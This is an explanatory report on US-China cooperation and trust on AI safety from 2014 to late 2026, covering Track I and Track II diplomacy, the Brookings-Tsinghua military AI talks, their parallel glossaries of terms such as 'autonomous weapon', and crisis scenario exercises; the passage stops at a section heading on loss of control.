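# Trust and US-China cooperation on AI safety since 2014

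## What the dialogue is about and who takes part

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and people in both countries have talked to each other about its dangers for about a decade. Individual researchers started the conversation, and think tanks and universities later organised private meetings. In May 2024 the two governments held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva, but these stopped after one session. In September 2026 the governments agreed to try again with a dialogue and an incident channel, a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

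The US and Chinese announcements use different names for the dialogue. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes a White House fact sheet on the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and reports that both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence", a favourite term of President Trump's, instead of "artificial intelligence". China's announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The two accounts otherwise match. In both, the governments will exchange views on risks and benefits, and have set the next session for November 2026.

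The two sides also describe the purpose of the dialogue differently. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, collected early statements in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published in its newsletter, aisafetychina. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminal gangs. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, wanted a "race to the top" on safety, in which both countries would "check brakes before setting off". By November Bessent was speaking more broadly. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expects the two countries to keep competing but thinks they must work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings.

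### Three tracks of diplomacy

Diplomats classify meetings like these by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, Track 2 talks are between private experts only, and Track 1.5 talks include both government officials and private experts.

Only Track I talks can bind a government. An official can promise that a ministry will answer a call at three in the morning, and can then order the staff to do it. But these talks are less flexible, because officials arrive with instructions and the other side may treat any idea they suggest as an offer. A promise from leaders also doesn't guarantee that agencies can carry it out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that when leaders endorse talks but no agency can test AI models, set thresholds and follow through, the result is "a channel rather than a process".

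Private experts have an advantage because they cannot make promises on behalf of their governments. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in a long-running Track II dialogue, explains in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that such meetings explore ideas rather than policies, and that governments keep "total deniability". If an idea is badly received, each government can truthfully say it never proposed it. Private experts also have more time than officials. Edelman points out that officials cannot sit through a hundred hours of discussion or write a fifty-page study of every detail, and hope outsiders will.

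Officials are often sceptical of Track II all the same, as Edelman's colleague Ryan Hass concedes, and their doubts are understandable. The National Committee on US-China Relations, a private American body, published a typical Track II text from an October 2025 dialogue on the digital economy. In it, both sides agree that AI poses "systemic risks that no single country can address alone" (NCUSCR, 2026). That may well be true, but the text doesn't require any ministry to act. Expertise is also a problem. Xu, in *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders*, finds that most participants in recent Track II talks on AI came from foreign policy and the military, with few scientists or people from industry. Such a group can discuss escalation but may include no one who knows how to test a model.

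Track 1.5 is a compromise. Officials hear the ideas at first hand, though their presence probably makes everyone else more careful.

The tracks are not fully separate, particularly in China. The Chinese foreign ministry has little technical capacity and, according to Asia Society, depends heavily on outside experts. One of them is Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who also chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. Conversations with such experts are unofficial, but some of what is said may reach the ministry. Former officials like Edelman and Hass give the American side similar connections but have no official authority.

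### Accidents, misuse and military use

"AI risk" covers at least three different problems, and rivals have different reasons to talk about each.

An AI accident is unintended harm or near-harm caused by error, malfunction or loss of control. For example, an electricity company might let an AI system write control software for its grid, and a fault in the code might black out a city. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, as when a criminal gang has a model search the same software for weaknesses, then shuts off the power and demands a ransom. In deliberate military use, a state's armed forces use AI for their own operations, for instance to pick targets for a drone. The last two categories overlap slightly, since a cyberattack by a government's own hackers could fall under either.

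Accidents look like the easiest topic for the two governments to discuss. Neither country benefits from a blackout caused by faulty code, advice on preventing one usually reveals nothing about secret weapons, and neither side has to admit to bad intentions. Military use looks like the hardest, since each government wants AI to give its own forces an edge. Misuse falls in between. Both governments fear a terrorist with a biological weapon, and Asia Society thinks biological and nuclear risks may offer the most workable early agenda for technical exchange. Hacking is more sensitive, because skill at finding software flaws is as useful to a state as to a gang, and Washington already complains of Chinese cyber operations against American infrastructure.

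Accidents are also a suitable topic for a modest form of cooperation that doesn't require a deal. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend "parallel" action, in which each country takes safety measures for its own benefit and tells the other how they went. Their short list of topics includes reliability failures, such as defective code and mistaken recommendations that could wreck critical infrastructure, as well as misuse for cyberattacks and weapons.

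So far the official record fits this argument only loosely. Bessent's first stated worry was misuse, and the two understandings that the countries' leaders have reached both concern military use. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These understandings may fit the argument better than they seem to. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that in 2024 each side already favored the restraint for its own reasons, so the two sides only had to negotiate when and where to announce it. The same could be true of the later statement. Neither is good evidence that the two countries could agree on a limit that one of them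 disliked.

### Trust, verification and the security dilemma

Trust here means being willing to rely on the other side's word. Verification is a way to check that the other side keeps a promise without relying on its word. Late in the Cold War, satellites photographed missile silos and inspectors counted missiles at their bases, so the United States and the Soviet Union did not have to believe each other's figures. AI is harder to check because a model is a set of files that its owner can copy and keep in any suitable data centre, and satellite photographs cannot show whether a military command system contains one.

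The better two countries can check each other's promises, the less they need to trust each other. Some cooperation requires little checking or trust. If American engineers publish a test for dangerous biological knowledge, Chinese engineers can run it on their own models and see whether it works. A call on an incident channel requires much more trust. If the caller says that a malfunctioning AI system, not an army, is attacking the other country's hospitals, the person who answers may have an hour to decide whether to believe it.

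Edelman says that the two governments "do not trust one another" on these issues and that the talks are based on mutual interest. MacCarthy and Schonander propose starting with exchanges of technical practice and leaving red lines and limits on model releases until gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. A confidence-building measure is a limited step, such as advance notice of a test or an exchange of information, that lowers the risk of one side misreading the other. It remains disputed whether trust has to come before cooperation or can grow out of it.

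Trust is scarce partly because of the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. A state that feels unsafe arms itself. Its neighbour cannot tell whether the weapons are for defence, so it feels less safe and arms too. Both can end up more frightened than before, even if neither wanted a fight. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, whose views aisafetychina summarises, sees the same pattern in AI. In Cai's view, the harder each country seeks security through a technological lead, the more insecurity both may create, unless they adopt shared guardrails. Even a safety measure can have this effect. An American executive order of June 2026 encourages companies to give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before release, so that security agencies can test the models' hacking abilities. Washington sees this as a precaution, but Asia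 Society warns that close work between the US government and AI companies can reinforce a belief in Beijing that those companies are becoming part of the national-security state. Similarly, Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can properly assess a system's safety without access to it, which Washington can easily hear as a demand for American technology.

### The main participants

- Brookings, a think tank in Washington, has held Track II talks on AI and national security with Tsinghua University since 2019.
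- Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, or CISS, studies security policy in Beijing; its deputy director, Xiao Qian, is Edelman's counterpart in those talks.
- Concordia AI links Chinese and foreign safety researchers, and Asia Society calls it "the most active Track 2 connector" between the two communities.
- The US Treasury, under Bessent, leads for the American government.
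- China's Vice Premier He Lifeng, who oversees trade negotiations with the United States, led the Chinese side in the talks of September 2026.

A finance minister and a trade negotiator are in charge of the AI safety talks because these grew out of the trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry places them under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In the 2024 meeting, by contrast, the White House and the State Department led for the United States and the foreign ministry led for China. The Chinese delegation drew on six ministries and party bodies, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024).

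The people who know how to test AI models mostly work elsewhere. Many of the American experts work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. CAISI relies on voluntary arrangements with AI companies and cannot stop a model's release. Its nearest Chinese equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutions. Several members test models, but the network itself does not. Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, meaning that the people who understand the models lack power, while officials who have it lack the means to evaluate them. It also considers mistrust a fundamental obstacle, but thinks the gap may be the more immediate one.

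### Timeline, 2014 to December 2026

- July 2014: The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI.
- July 2017: China's government issues a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.
- May 2019: Chinese research institutions and companies publish the Beijing AI Principles.
- 2019: Brookings and Tsinghua begin their Track II talks on AI and national security.
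- October 2022: The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China.
- October 2023: Chinese and Western scientists hold the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, at Ditchley Park in England.
- 1 November 2023: Both countries sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain.
- 15 November 2023: Biden and Xi, meeting at Woodside, California, back talks between government experts on AI.
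- 14 May 2024: Officials hold the first government talks on AI, in Geneva.
- 16 November 2024: Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- February 2025: Chinese institutions unveil the China AI Safety and Development Association.
- 7 April 2026: The American company Anthropic announces Claude Mythos, a model that finds unknown software flaws, and withholds it from the public.
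- 13–15 May 2026: Trump visits Beijing, and China announces an agreement to start a government dialogue on AI.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs the executive order on testing frontier models.
- 20 September 2026: Bessent, after talks with He Lifeng in New York, says the United States has proposed a system of notification for AI incidents.
- 26 September 2026: Both governments announce the dialogue and the incident channel.
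- 16 November 2026: The US Commerce Department further restricts China's access to advanced AI chips.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent, agree on human involvement in military AI decisions.
- Mid-December 2026: Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

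## The first contacts between researchers, 2014 to 2019

American and Chinese researchers learned each other's views on AI safety through books, open letters and conferences. Western organisations, several of them British, ran most of the meetings. In the early years, almost nobody from a Chinese institution attended.

### The starting point in 2014

In July 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He argued that people might be unable to control a machine far more intelligent than themselves, and that researchers should work out how to control one before anybody builds it. The same year a group including Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, started the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

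China and the United States had no organised dialogue on AI safety in 2014, and still seem to have had none in January 2019. That month Brian Tse, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a talk called *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI* (2019). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most intellectual work. Tse ended by listing topics for further research and discussion, including a "Track II dialogue in AGI safety" between the two countries. The Brookings-Tsinghua talks began in October 2019.

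Bostrom's ideas also reached Chinese readers. A Taiwanese bookseller's page for a 2016 reprint of his *Superintelligence* points to a Chinese translation in traditional characters, the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The translation's subtitle means roughly "the best answer to AI risk", which is much more confident than the original "Paths, Dangers, Strategies". Bostrom also spoke in China twice in 2017, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. Tsinghua University hosted a talk to chief executives including Pony Ma of Tencent and Richard Liu of the online retailer JD.com. A few weeks later Bostrom addressed the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin, where Jack Ma of Alibaba and Robin Li of Baidu also spoke.

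An FLI open letter on AI also attracted notice. Tse's slides quote Huang Tiejun, who chaired the computer science department at Peking University, responding to the news that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had signed it. Huang thought the machines they had in mind would arrive, "optimistically speaking", in 15 to 30 years. If the translation is accurate, that phrase suggests he was looking forward to them.

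### Puerto Rico, Asilomar and Puerto Rico again

The letter came out of a conference that FLI held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. FLI counted about 80 participants, including leading AI researchers, company founders, economists and lawyers. The organisers excluded journalists and barred participants from repeating each other's remarks without permission, so that people could speak freely about topics such as an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. The programme in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists no speaker from a Chinese institution.

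Shortly afterwards FLI published the letter, which called for research to make AI systems reliable and beneficial. People signed it as individuals, so it did not commit any government or company to anything. In May 2016 China Daily interviewed one of the organisers, the roboticist Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, about a new Chinese translation of a book on the same subject (Yang, 2016, *Chinese edition of Technological Singularity comes at right time*).

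FLI held its next conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The conference produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, one of which is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The three co-founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute that studies threats to human survival, all gave talks or appeared on panels, according to the centre's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). Tallinn is one of the three.

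China played a very small part in writing the principles. FLI's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists only one person who worked for a Chinese organisation, Andrew Ng, who was Baidu's chief scientist and also taught at Stanford.

Jeffrey Ding, an Oxford graduate student who followed Chinese AI policy, looked for other signs of contact for his March 2018 Future of Humanity Institute report, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. FLI's safety grants had supported 37 researchers and 45 publications, but no research at a Chinese institution. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who had signed its letter for a ban on autonomous weapons, three worked at Chinese institutions, all at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Ding concluded that China had a "low level of engagement" with Western countries on AI safety. That seems right, but the figures come from one Western organisation's guest lists, grants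 and petitions, so they reflect whom FLI knew as well as what Chinese researchers cared about.

Some Chinese experts were reading FLI's work. In November 2017, Tencent's research institute and CAICT, a government think tank, published a book on AI strategy with a chapter on the Asilomar Principles. Ding translated parts of it. The chapter calls for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI, probably an allusion to the spell that restrains the Monkey King in the novel *Journey to the West*. At the book's launch, the dean of Tsinghua's law school said people should embrace AI rather than worry too much, while the head of a communications law institute wanted scholars to tackle the legal problems early.

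When FLI returned to Puerto Rico in January 2019, at least six people from mainland Chinese institutions took part, compared with one in 2017. FLI's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019) includes biographies of Huang, Hang Su of Tsinghua and three people from Tencent. The schedule in Gronlund (2019), *Beneficial AGI 2019*, adds Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

They also had prominent places on the programme. Huang joined a panel on whether to build superintelligence at all. Zeng debated possible routes to AGI with Bostrom and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI. Jason Si, Tencent's deputy general counsel, discussed how companies and universities could cooperate, and his colleague Jeff Cao discussed what laws and agreements AI would need.

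No one from a Chinese institution spoke in the sessions on safety techniques, which covered topics such as training a system from human feedback and measuring its unwanted side effects. Su worked on robust and interpretable AI, so there was interest in the subject, but these contacts dealt less with technical work on preventing accidents than with ethics and governance.

### China's national plan and the Beijing AI Principles

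China's State Council, its cabinet, published its national AI plan in July 2017, six months after Asilomar. Ding writes that this was the first time the government outlined AI safety measures. By 2025 China was to have initial AI laws and ethical norms and the beginnings of an ability to assess and control AI security. By 2030 the laws and norms were to be more comprehensive. The State Council gave no further specifics. It also wanted China to take part in global AI governance and to deepen international cooperation on rules.

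Safety was a small part of a plan to lead the world in AI, and the Chinese word for it, *anquan*, also means security, so translators have to decide how to render it. DigiChina's *Translation*, from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, rendered the title of a 2018 CAICT white paper on the subject as "AI Security White Paper". Tse called the same document the "AI Security/Safety White Paper". Parts of it are about unreliable AI, including models that fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool them, but an American who reads "security" in the title may expect a text about hackers and state control.

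The passage that Tse translated from the white paper recommends that China set up research centres overseas and begin international cooperation on technical research, partly to make AI safer. It also recommends that China use those contacts to follow the latest research and move from narrow AI towards general AI. A Western safety researcher could reasonably welcome the first aim and feel uneasy about the second.

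The Beijing AI Principles dealt with long-term risk more directly. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, released them on 25 May 2019, with Zeng as lead drafter. Peking University, Tsinghua and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences endorsed them, as did an industry alliance that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Huang, who like Zeng had spoken in Puerto Rico that January, was the alliance's secretary general.

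The full version in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* has 15 headings. Three of them bear most closely on safety between countries:

- "Control Risks" asks developers to keep making AI systems more robust, reliable and controllable, and to protect the surroundings in which the systems operate.
- "Harmony and Cooperation" asks for governance across organisations and regions, in order to share experience and avoid a "malicious AI race".
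- "Long-term Planning" encourages continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence.

A signatory of the Asilomar Principles would have found little to object to in the Beijing AI Principles. The wording was vague enough that nobody had to change anything. The Beijing principles don't define a malicious race, identify anyone who should stop running one, or provide a way to check compliance. TechNode (2019), a news site that covers Chinese technology, found them "bland and unsurprising" on the surface but thought they moved the global discussion forward.

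In June a national expert group followed with its own governance principles, which DigiChina also translated. The group wrote that developers should prevent misuse of AI and prohibit malicious applications. The sequence suggests that researchers' ideas and official policy were developing close together, though it doesn't prove that one led to the other.

China was interested in shared rules for AI, but it also wanted to write them. In the 2017 book, the Tencent and CAICT researchers urged China to go "from being a follower to being a leader" in AI legislation and regulation. Ding reports that when the main international standards bodies formed an AI committee, countries competed hard over who would chair it and where it would first meet. A senior director at Huawei became chair, and the committee first met in Beijing in April 2018.

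### The go-betweens

A small number of people carried ideas between the US and Chinese research communities, and many of them worked outside both countries' governments and AI laboratories.

Tse is the clearest example. In the 2019 talk, Tse introduced a mostly Western audience to Chinese thinkers who took extreme risks seriously. One was Zhou Zhihua, a leading machine learning researcher, who had said that serious researchers "should not touch strong AI", meaning AI with general human-like abilities. Tse also carried ideas in the other direction, setting a warning about AI races from the American company OpenAI beside a Chinese translation. Tse ended by proposing joint research on safety techniques, Chinese membership of industry alliances, closer ties among researchers and work on the principles both sides already shared. Tse had also supplied the points on low engagement in Ding's report.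 Tse later founded Concordia AI and appears as its chief executive in the programme of a 2023 conference at HKUST, a Hong Kong university.

Ding worked mainly as a translator, putting Chinese writing on AI into English in a weekly newsletter, ChinAI, for readers who would otherwise never have seen it. *The Bostrom of China?*, one issue of the newsletter, was devoted to Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Zhao regarded superintelligence as a threat to human existence, a danger Bostrom's readers would have recognised. Zhao's conditions for making it safe included energy so abundant that people and machines would not compete for it, and a device that would destroy any AI system that tried to rewrite its own program. Zhao also wanted a new world politics, probably unfamiliar to Bostrom's readers, based on *tianxia*, or "all under heaven", an old Chinese idea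 of a single order that includes everyone.

Zeng was a scientist, the drafter of the Beijing principles and a regular speaker abroad. According to a later biography in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop* (2023), Zeng also sat on China's national AI governance committee and on expert groups at UNESCO and the World Health Organization. A conversation with Zeng at a conference was therefore more likely to reach people who wrote policy than one with most other academics.

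Others brought people together. Bing Song, a former Goldman Sachs executive, ran the Beijing centre of the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank. Danit Gal had studied at Peking University and advised a centre at Tsinghua before moving to a university in Tokyo. Both took part in a meeting in Tokyo in October 2017, which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER helped to organise and where participants discussed how to avoid an AI arms race. The University of Tokyo's *Beneficial AI Tokyo* describes most safety initiatives of the time as Western and "mainly from Anglophone countries". In Puerto Rico in 2019, Gal moderated a panel about cooperation between governments, and Song was one of the speakers.

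Much of this network ran through Oxford, Cambridge and Tokyo. That was probably an advantage, since a Chinese professor could accept an invitation from a British university without appearing to negotiate with Americans. But it also meant that few of the people involved could get a response from anyone in Washington.

### Misunderstanding, values and rivalry

In May 2020 several of these go-betweens published a paper on why cooperation was so hard. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), a group from Cambridge and Beijing that included Zeng, argued that misunderstanding and mistrust between cultures often hinder Europe and North America's cooperation with East Asia more than fundamental disagreements about ethics do. This made them optimistic, because misunderstandings are much easier to correct than values are to change.

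Their definition of cooperation did not require every part of the world to adopt the same standards, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. In a summary for CSER, the group also warned about stories of an AI "race" between superpowers. Such stories tend to go with a belief that the competitors' values are irreconcilable, which makes cooperation look pointless. Without cooperation, countries under competitive pressure may spend too little on safety. The group proposed translating important documents, exchanging researchers and agreeing on questions to study together.

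Some Westerners believed that China had no debate about AI ethics, which Ding called a "fiction". The belief was false, and language was an obvious reason why it survived. Even Ding, who specialised in the subject, had never heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the essay. The Chinese presence at FLI's conferences grew quickly once organisers and go-betweens made the effort to invite people, and nobody had to settle a disagreement about values beforehand.

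But the Chinese thinkers whom Tse and Ding translated may not have been typical. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, found that the way China's AI community discussed safety had changed significantly in the two years to August 2024. If so, Zhou and Zhao were discussing safety before most Chinese researchers were, and a Westerner who thought in 2018 that most had other priorities may have been right.

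Similar principles are also weaker evidence of similar values than they seem. The Beijing AI Principles call for respect for privacy, freedom and rights. Ding's report describes China's police ministry building a huge facial recognition database and trying out far-reaching surveillance in Xinjiang, a region with a large Muslim population. American objections to this did not necessarily come from a misunderstanding. In *Lost in Translation*, a study from August 2026, many participants said that widely used AI ethics frameworks fail in other settings because they rest on particular cultural assumptions about harm and fairness. The study isn't specifically about the United States and China, but if its participants are right, a good translation will sometimes reveal a disagreement that vague wording had hidden.

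Rivalry was also a problem, and better understanding can make a rival's aims look more worrying. *The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI* (2020) recounts that Ding thought the popular comparison with an arms race was "overblown". But when Chinese leaders announced that they meant to lead the world in AI, Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google's parent company, understood that aim clearly and urged Washington to answer with a strategy of its own.

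Tse's examples of research partnerships had a similar fate. They included MIT's with the Chinese companies SenseTime and iFlytek, and Berkeley's with Huawei. By the end of 2019 the US government had put all three companies on a trade blacklist, citing national security in Huawei's case and repression in Xinjiang in the other two. More exchange programmes would hardly have changed those decisions.

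The 2020 diagnosis is therefore most convincing for AI accidents. Neither country wants those, whatever its views on privacy, so the engineers may need little more than a shared language and some personal acquaintance. The diagnosis is much less convincing for surveillance or weapons, where the two governments know they want different things.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zeng followed some of their own advice and went on to chair yearly workshops on cross-cultural cooperation. CSER's *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023) records the third, held in December 2022. In *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, Gabbott called the paper "fairly remarkable" but wrote that it had received surprisingly little attention beyond specialist academics.

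## The Brookings-Tsinghua talks on military AI

The first contacts between researchers dealt mostly with ethics and the long-term future of AI. In October 2019 Brookings and CISS, Tsinghua's security centre, began bringing together a different group, mainly retired officers, former officials and security scholars, to discuss weapons. The talks have continued through three US administrations and the COVID-19 pandemic, and the teams held their fourteenth round in February 2026.

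### Origins and participants

Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of a public event, contains the fullest account of how the talks began. Tsinghua hosted an international forum in July 2019 with a special session on AI. Xiao Qian recalled that Brookings afterwards asked Fu Ying, the chair of CISS and a former vice foreign minister, whether they could hold a dialogue on AI and national security.

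Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks for Brookings, said that people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race while the two governments barely communicated about it. His group feared that this lack of communication would contribute to a security dilemma. They also thought that nuclear norms had started between the two superpowers and then spread, so it seemed sensible to begin with two countries.

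Fu led the early rounds with John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings. In *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, Fu and Allen (2020) describe the first three rounds, each a day long. The teams met in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020 and online that October. When they could travel again, they met in third countries, and by January 2025 they had held 11 rounds. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, a charity founded by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, funded the talks. Colin Kahl, who had been the Pentagon's top policy official under Biden, later took over the American delegation.

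CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) names 17 members of the Chinese team and says a few important members "prefer not to be identified". Two of those named were retired senior colonels from China's National Defense University. Most of the others studied international relations, security or law, though one, Liu Wei, ran a laboratory on how people work with computers. The Americans have included Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and Michael Sellitto of Anthropic. Tucker Hamilton, a former head of AI testing for the US Air Force, co-chaired a session in February 2025, according to CISS's report on the twelfth round (2025).

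### Privacy and the early memos

The participants agreed at the start to avoid publicity. They kept their findings confidential until December 2020, when Fu and Allen published a pair of essays. Meserole thought that the privacy, the dinners and the side conversations all built trust. The participants had got to know each other in person before the pandemic forced them online.

Before the first rounds, each team also wrote memos setting out its understanding of various topics. Meserole found the memos on failure modes, the ways AI systems go wrong, the most valuable. If American officers think their Chinese counterparts don't know that an image-recognition system can mistake a bus for a tank, they will expect China to field such systems without safeguards, and may rush their own into service to keep up. A memo showing that Chinese experts understand the problem removes that reason to rush.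 Meserole believed the memos had helped answer people who wanted to deploy military AI before it was ready, but didn't name any weapon that either country delayed as a result.

### What the two teams agreed on

In the first rounds, the teams discussed whether certain targets or areas should be off limits to AI weapons, how to keep the weapons' use proportionate and under human oversight, what data to train them on, and how the two countries should help write international norms.

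In their essays, Fu and Allen gave different reasons for acting soon. Fu thought a worldwide ban on AI weapons was out of reach and their spread "all but inevitable", so holding them to existing law was more practical. The Chinese team proposed grading weapons in five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, to make the human role at each level clearer. Allen was more concerned with timing, because serious debate about rules for cyberspace had begun only after people had built and exploited the networks, whereas most AI weapons were still immature. An army that has paid for a weapon and planned around it will be less willing to give it up.

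By April 2024 the teams had reached three main understandings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*:

- The use of AI weapons should follow international law, especially the principles of distinction (attack military targets, not civilians) and proportionality (do not cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain).
- AI weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control".
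- Humans, not AI systems, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it.

The 2020 essays had already made the first two points, but not the nuclear one. The teams had also agreed in 2020 that machine-learning systems often fail in unexpected ways, and that both countries therefore needed more testing and research into AI that people can explain. Allen cautioned that these were the experts' views and not necessarily those of their governments.

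### The glossary

Both sides can easily agree on a phrase like "appropriate human oversight" because each can decide what is appropriate. The teams found that they lacked shared definitions even for basic terms, which kept them from understanding each other precisely. Xiao noted that five nuclear powers, including the United States and China, had set an encouraging precedent in 2022 by publishing a joint glossary of nuclear terms after ten years of difficult discussion.

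The two teams compared definitions instead of negotiating them, which was quicker. CISS first proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42. Each side then compiled its own definitions, drawing where possible on what its government had published, and explained them to the other. They discussed six terms in Munich in February 2024 and 23 in Bali that June. In August they released two parallel, unofficial glossaries.

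Negotiators who want a single definition of "autonomy" may spend years on it and settle on wording vague enough to suit everyone, which hides the disagreement they set out to find. Comparing the two sides' definitions leaves the disagreement visible and doesn't require either side to concede anything. In China Daily, a state-run newspaper, Dong Ting of CISS said, "It's about understanding why we define things differently." The same article calls the result a "shared glossary", which makes the two texts sound more alike than they are.

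### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

The entry on autonomous weapons shows the difference. The American definition in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), taken from a Pentagon directive, is a weapon system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The definition describes what a machine can do and contains no value judgment.

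The Chinese team, in CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), relied on a paper that China submitted to UN talks in 2022. That paper sorts autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has at least these five features:

- it is lethal
- it needs no human intervention or control throughout its mission
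- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- it learns and expands its functions in ways that humans cannot predict

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it stays under human control, allows people to intervene at any time and complies with the law of war.

American and Chinese officials could misunderstand each other after an incident because they may mean different things by "autonomous weapon". If a Chinese drone picked out and sank an American patrol boat while an operator who could have stopped it was looking at another screen, Washington might ask Beijing whether an autonomous weapon had fired. By the American definition it had, because the drone chose and attacked its own target. A Chinese official thinking of the unacceptable kind could honestly answer no, since the drone had an off switch, and Washington might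 conclude that a person ordered the attack. Conversely, if an American admiral admitted that an autonomous weapon had caused an accident, a Chinese officer might picture a machine that kills indiscriminately and cannot be stopped.

The difference also affects arms control. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, as the wording seems to require, the ban would cover very little, because few commanders want a weapon that attacks indiscriminately and can't be switched off. An American who hears that China favours a ban on autonomous weapons could easily expect a much broader one.

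The teams also define "meaningful human control" differently. The Chinese team notes that this isn't an official military term and takes it to mean that humans confirm critical steps, such as verifying the target and approving the strike. The American definition requires that operators make informed decisions, that they have enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and that the weapon be designed and tested for effective control. A sailor who turns on a well-tested defence system and lets it shoot down incoming missiles could satisfy the American definition but probably not the Chinese one.

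This method only works on what governments publish. Schneider observed that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the American team was still waiting for similar statements from China. CISS had to fill some gaps with encyclopaedias, scholars' writings and a defence dictionary from 2001. These may be a poor guide to how the Chinese military would use an AI weapon today.

### The scenario exercises

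The two sides also worked through imaginary crises. Schneider, who designed many of them, began with simple hypotheticals to move people away from prepared remarks. The subjects included the accidental use of an AI-enabled conventional weapon, disinformation, and AI in nuclear decisions. In later in-person games, Chinese and American experts sat on the same teams and dealt with an AI mistake that threatened to escalate a conventional war. Schneider left the countries unnamed so that either could have caused the mistake. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and their choices showed what each considered most dangerous.

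Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant who specialises in cybersecurity, came away thinking that AI could bring commanders better information faster but also added uncertainties that could lead to escalation. Lu also thought that none of the players wanted events to get out of control, so almost all of them stressed keeping a human in the loop. Schneider said the games had also exposed disagreements and misperceptions, but gave no examples.

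These accounts don't include the players' moves or the outcomes. The mixed teams also removed much of the problem, since teammates have little reason to suspect each other of lying about an accident. The exercises are therefore better evidence of a shared fear than of how the two governments would behave.

A separate Track II dialogue, which met in Thailand in May 2024, addressed suspicion more directly. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes how participants role-played a case in which a faulty algorithm kills a pilot from the other country. They quickly saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the weapon's owner had already done a great deal of work on safety and transparency. An American participant called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese". The group then worked on standards for testing AI weapons and investigating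 accidents.

### From weapons to loss of control

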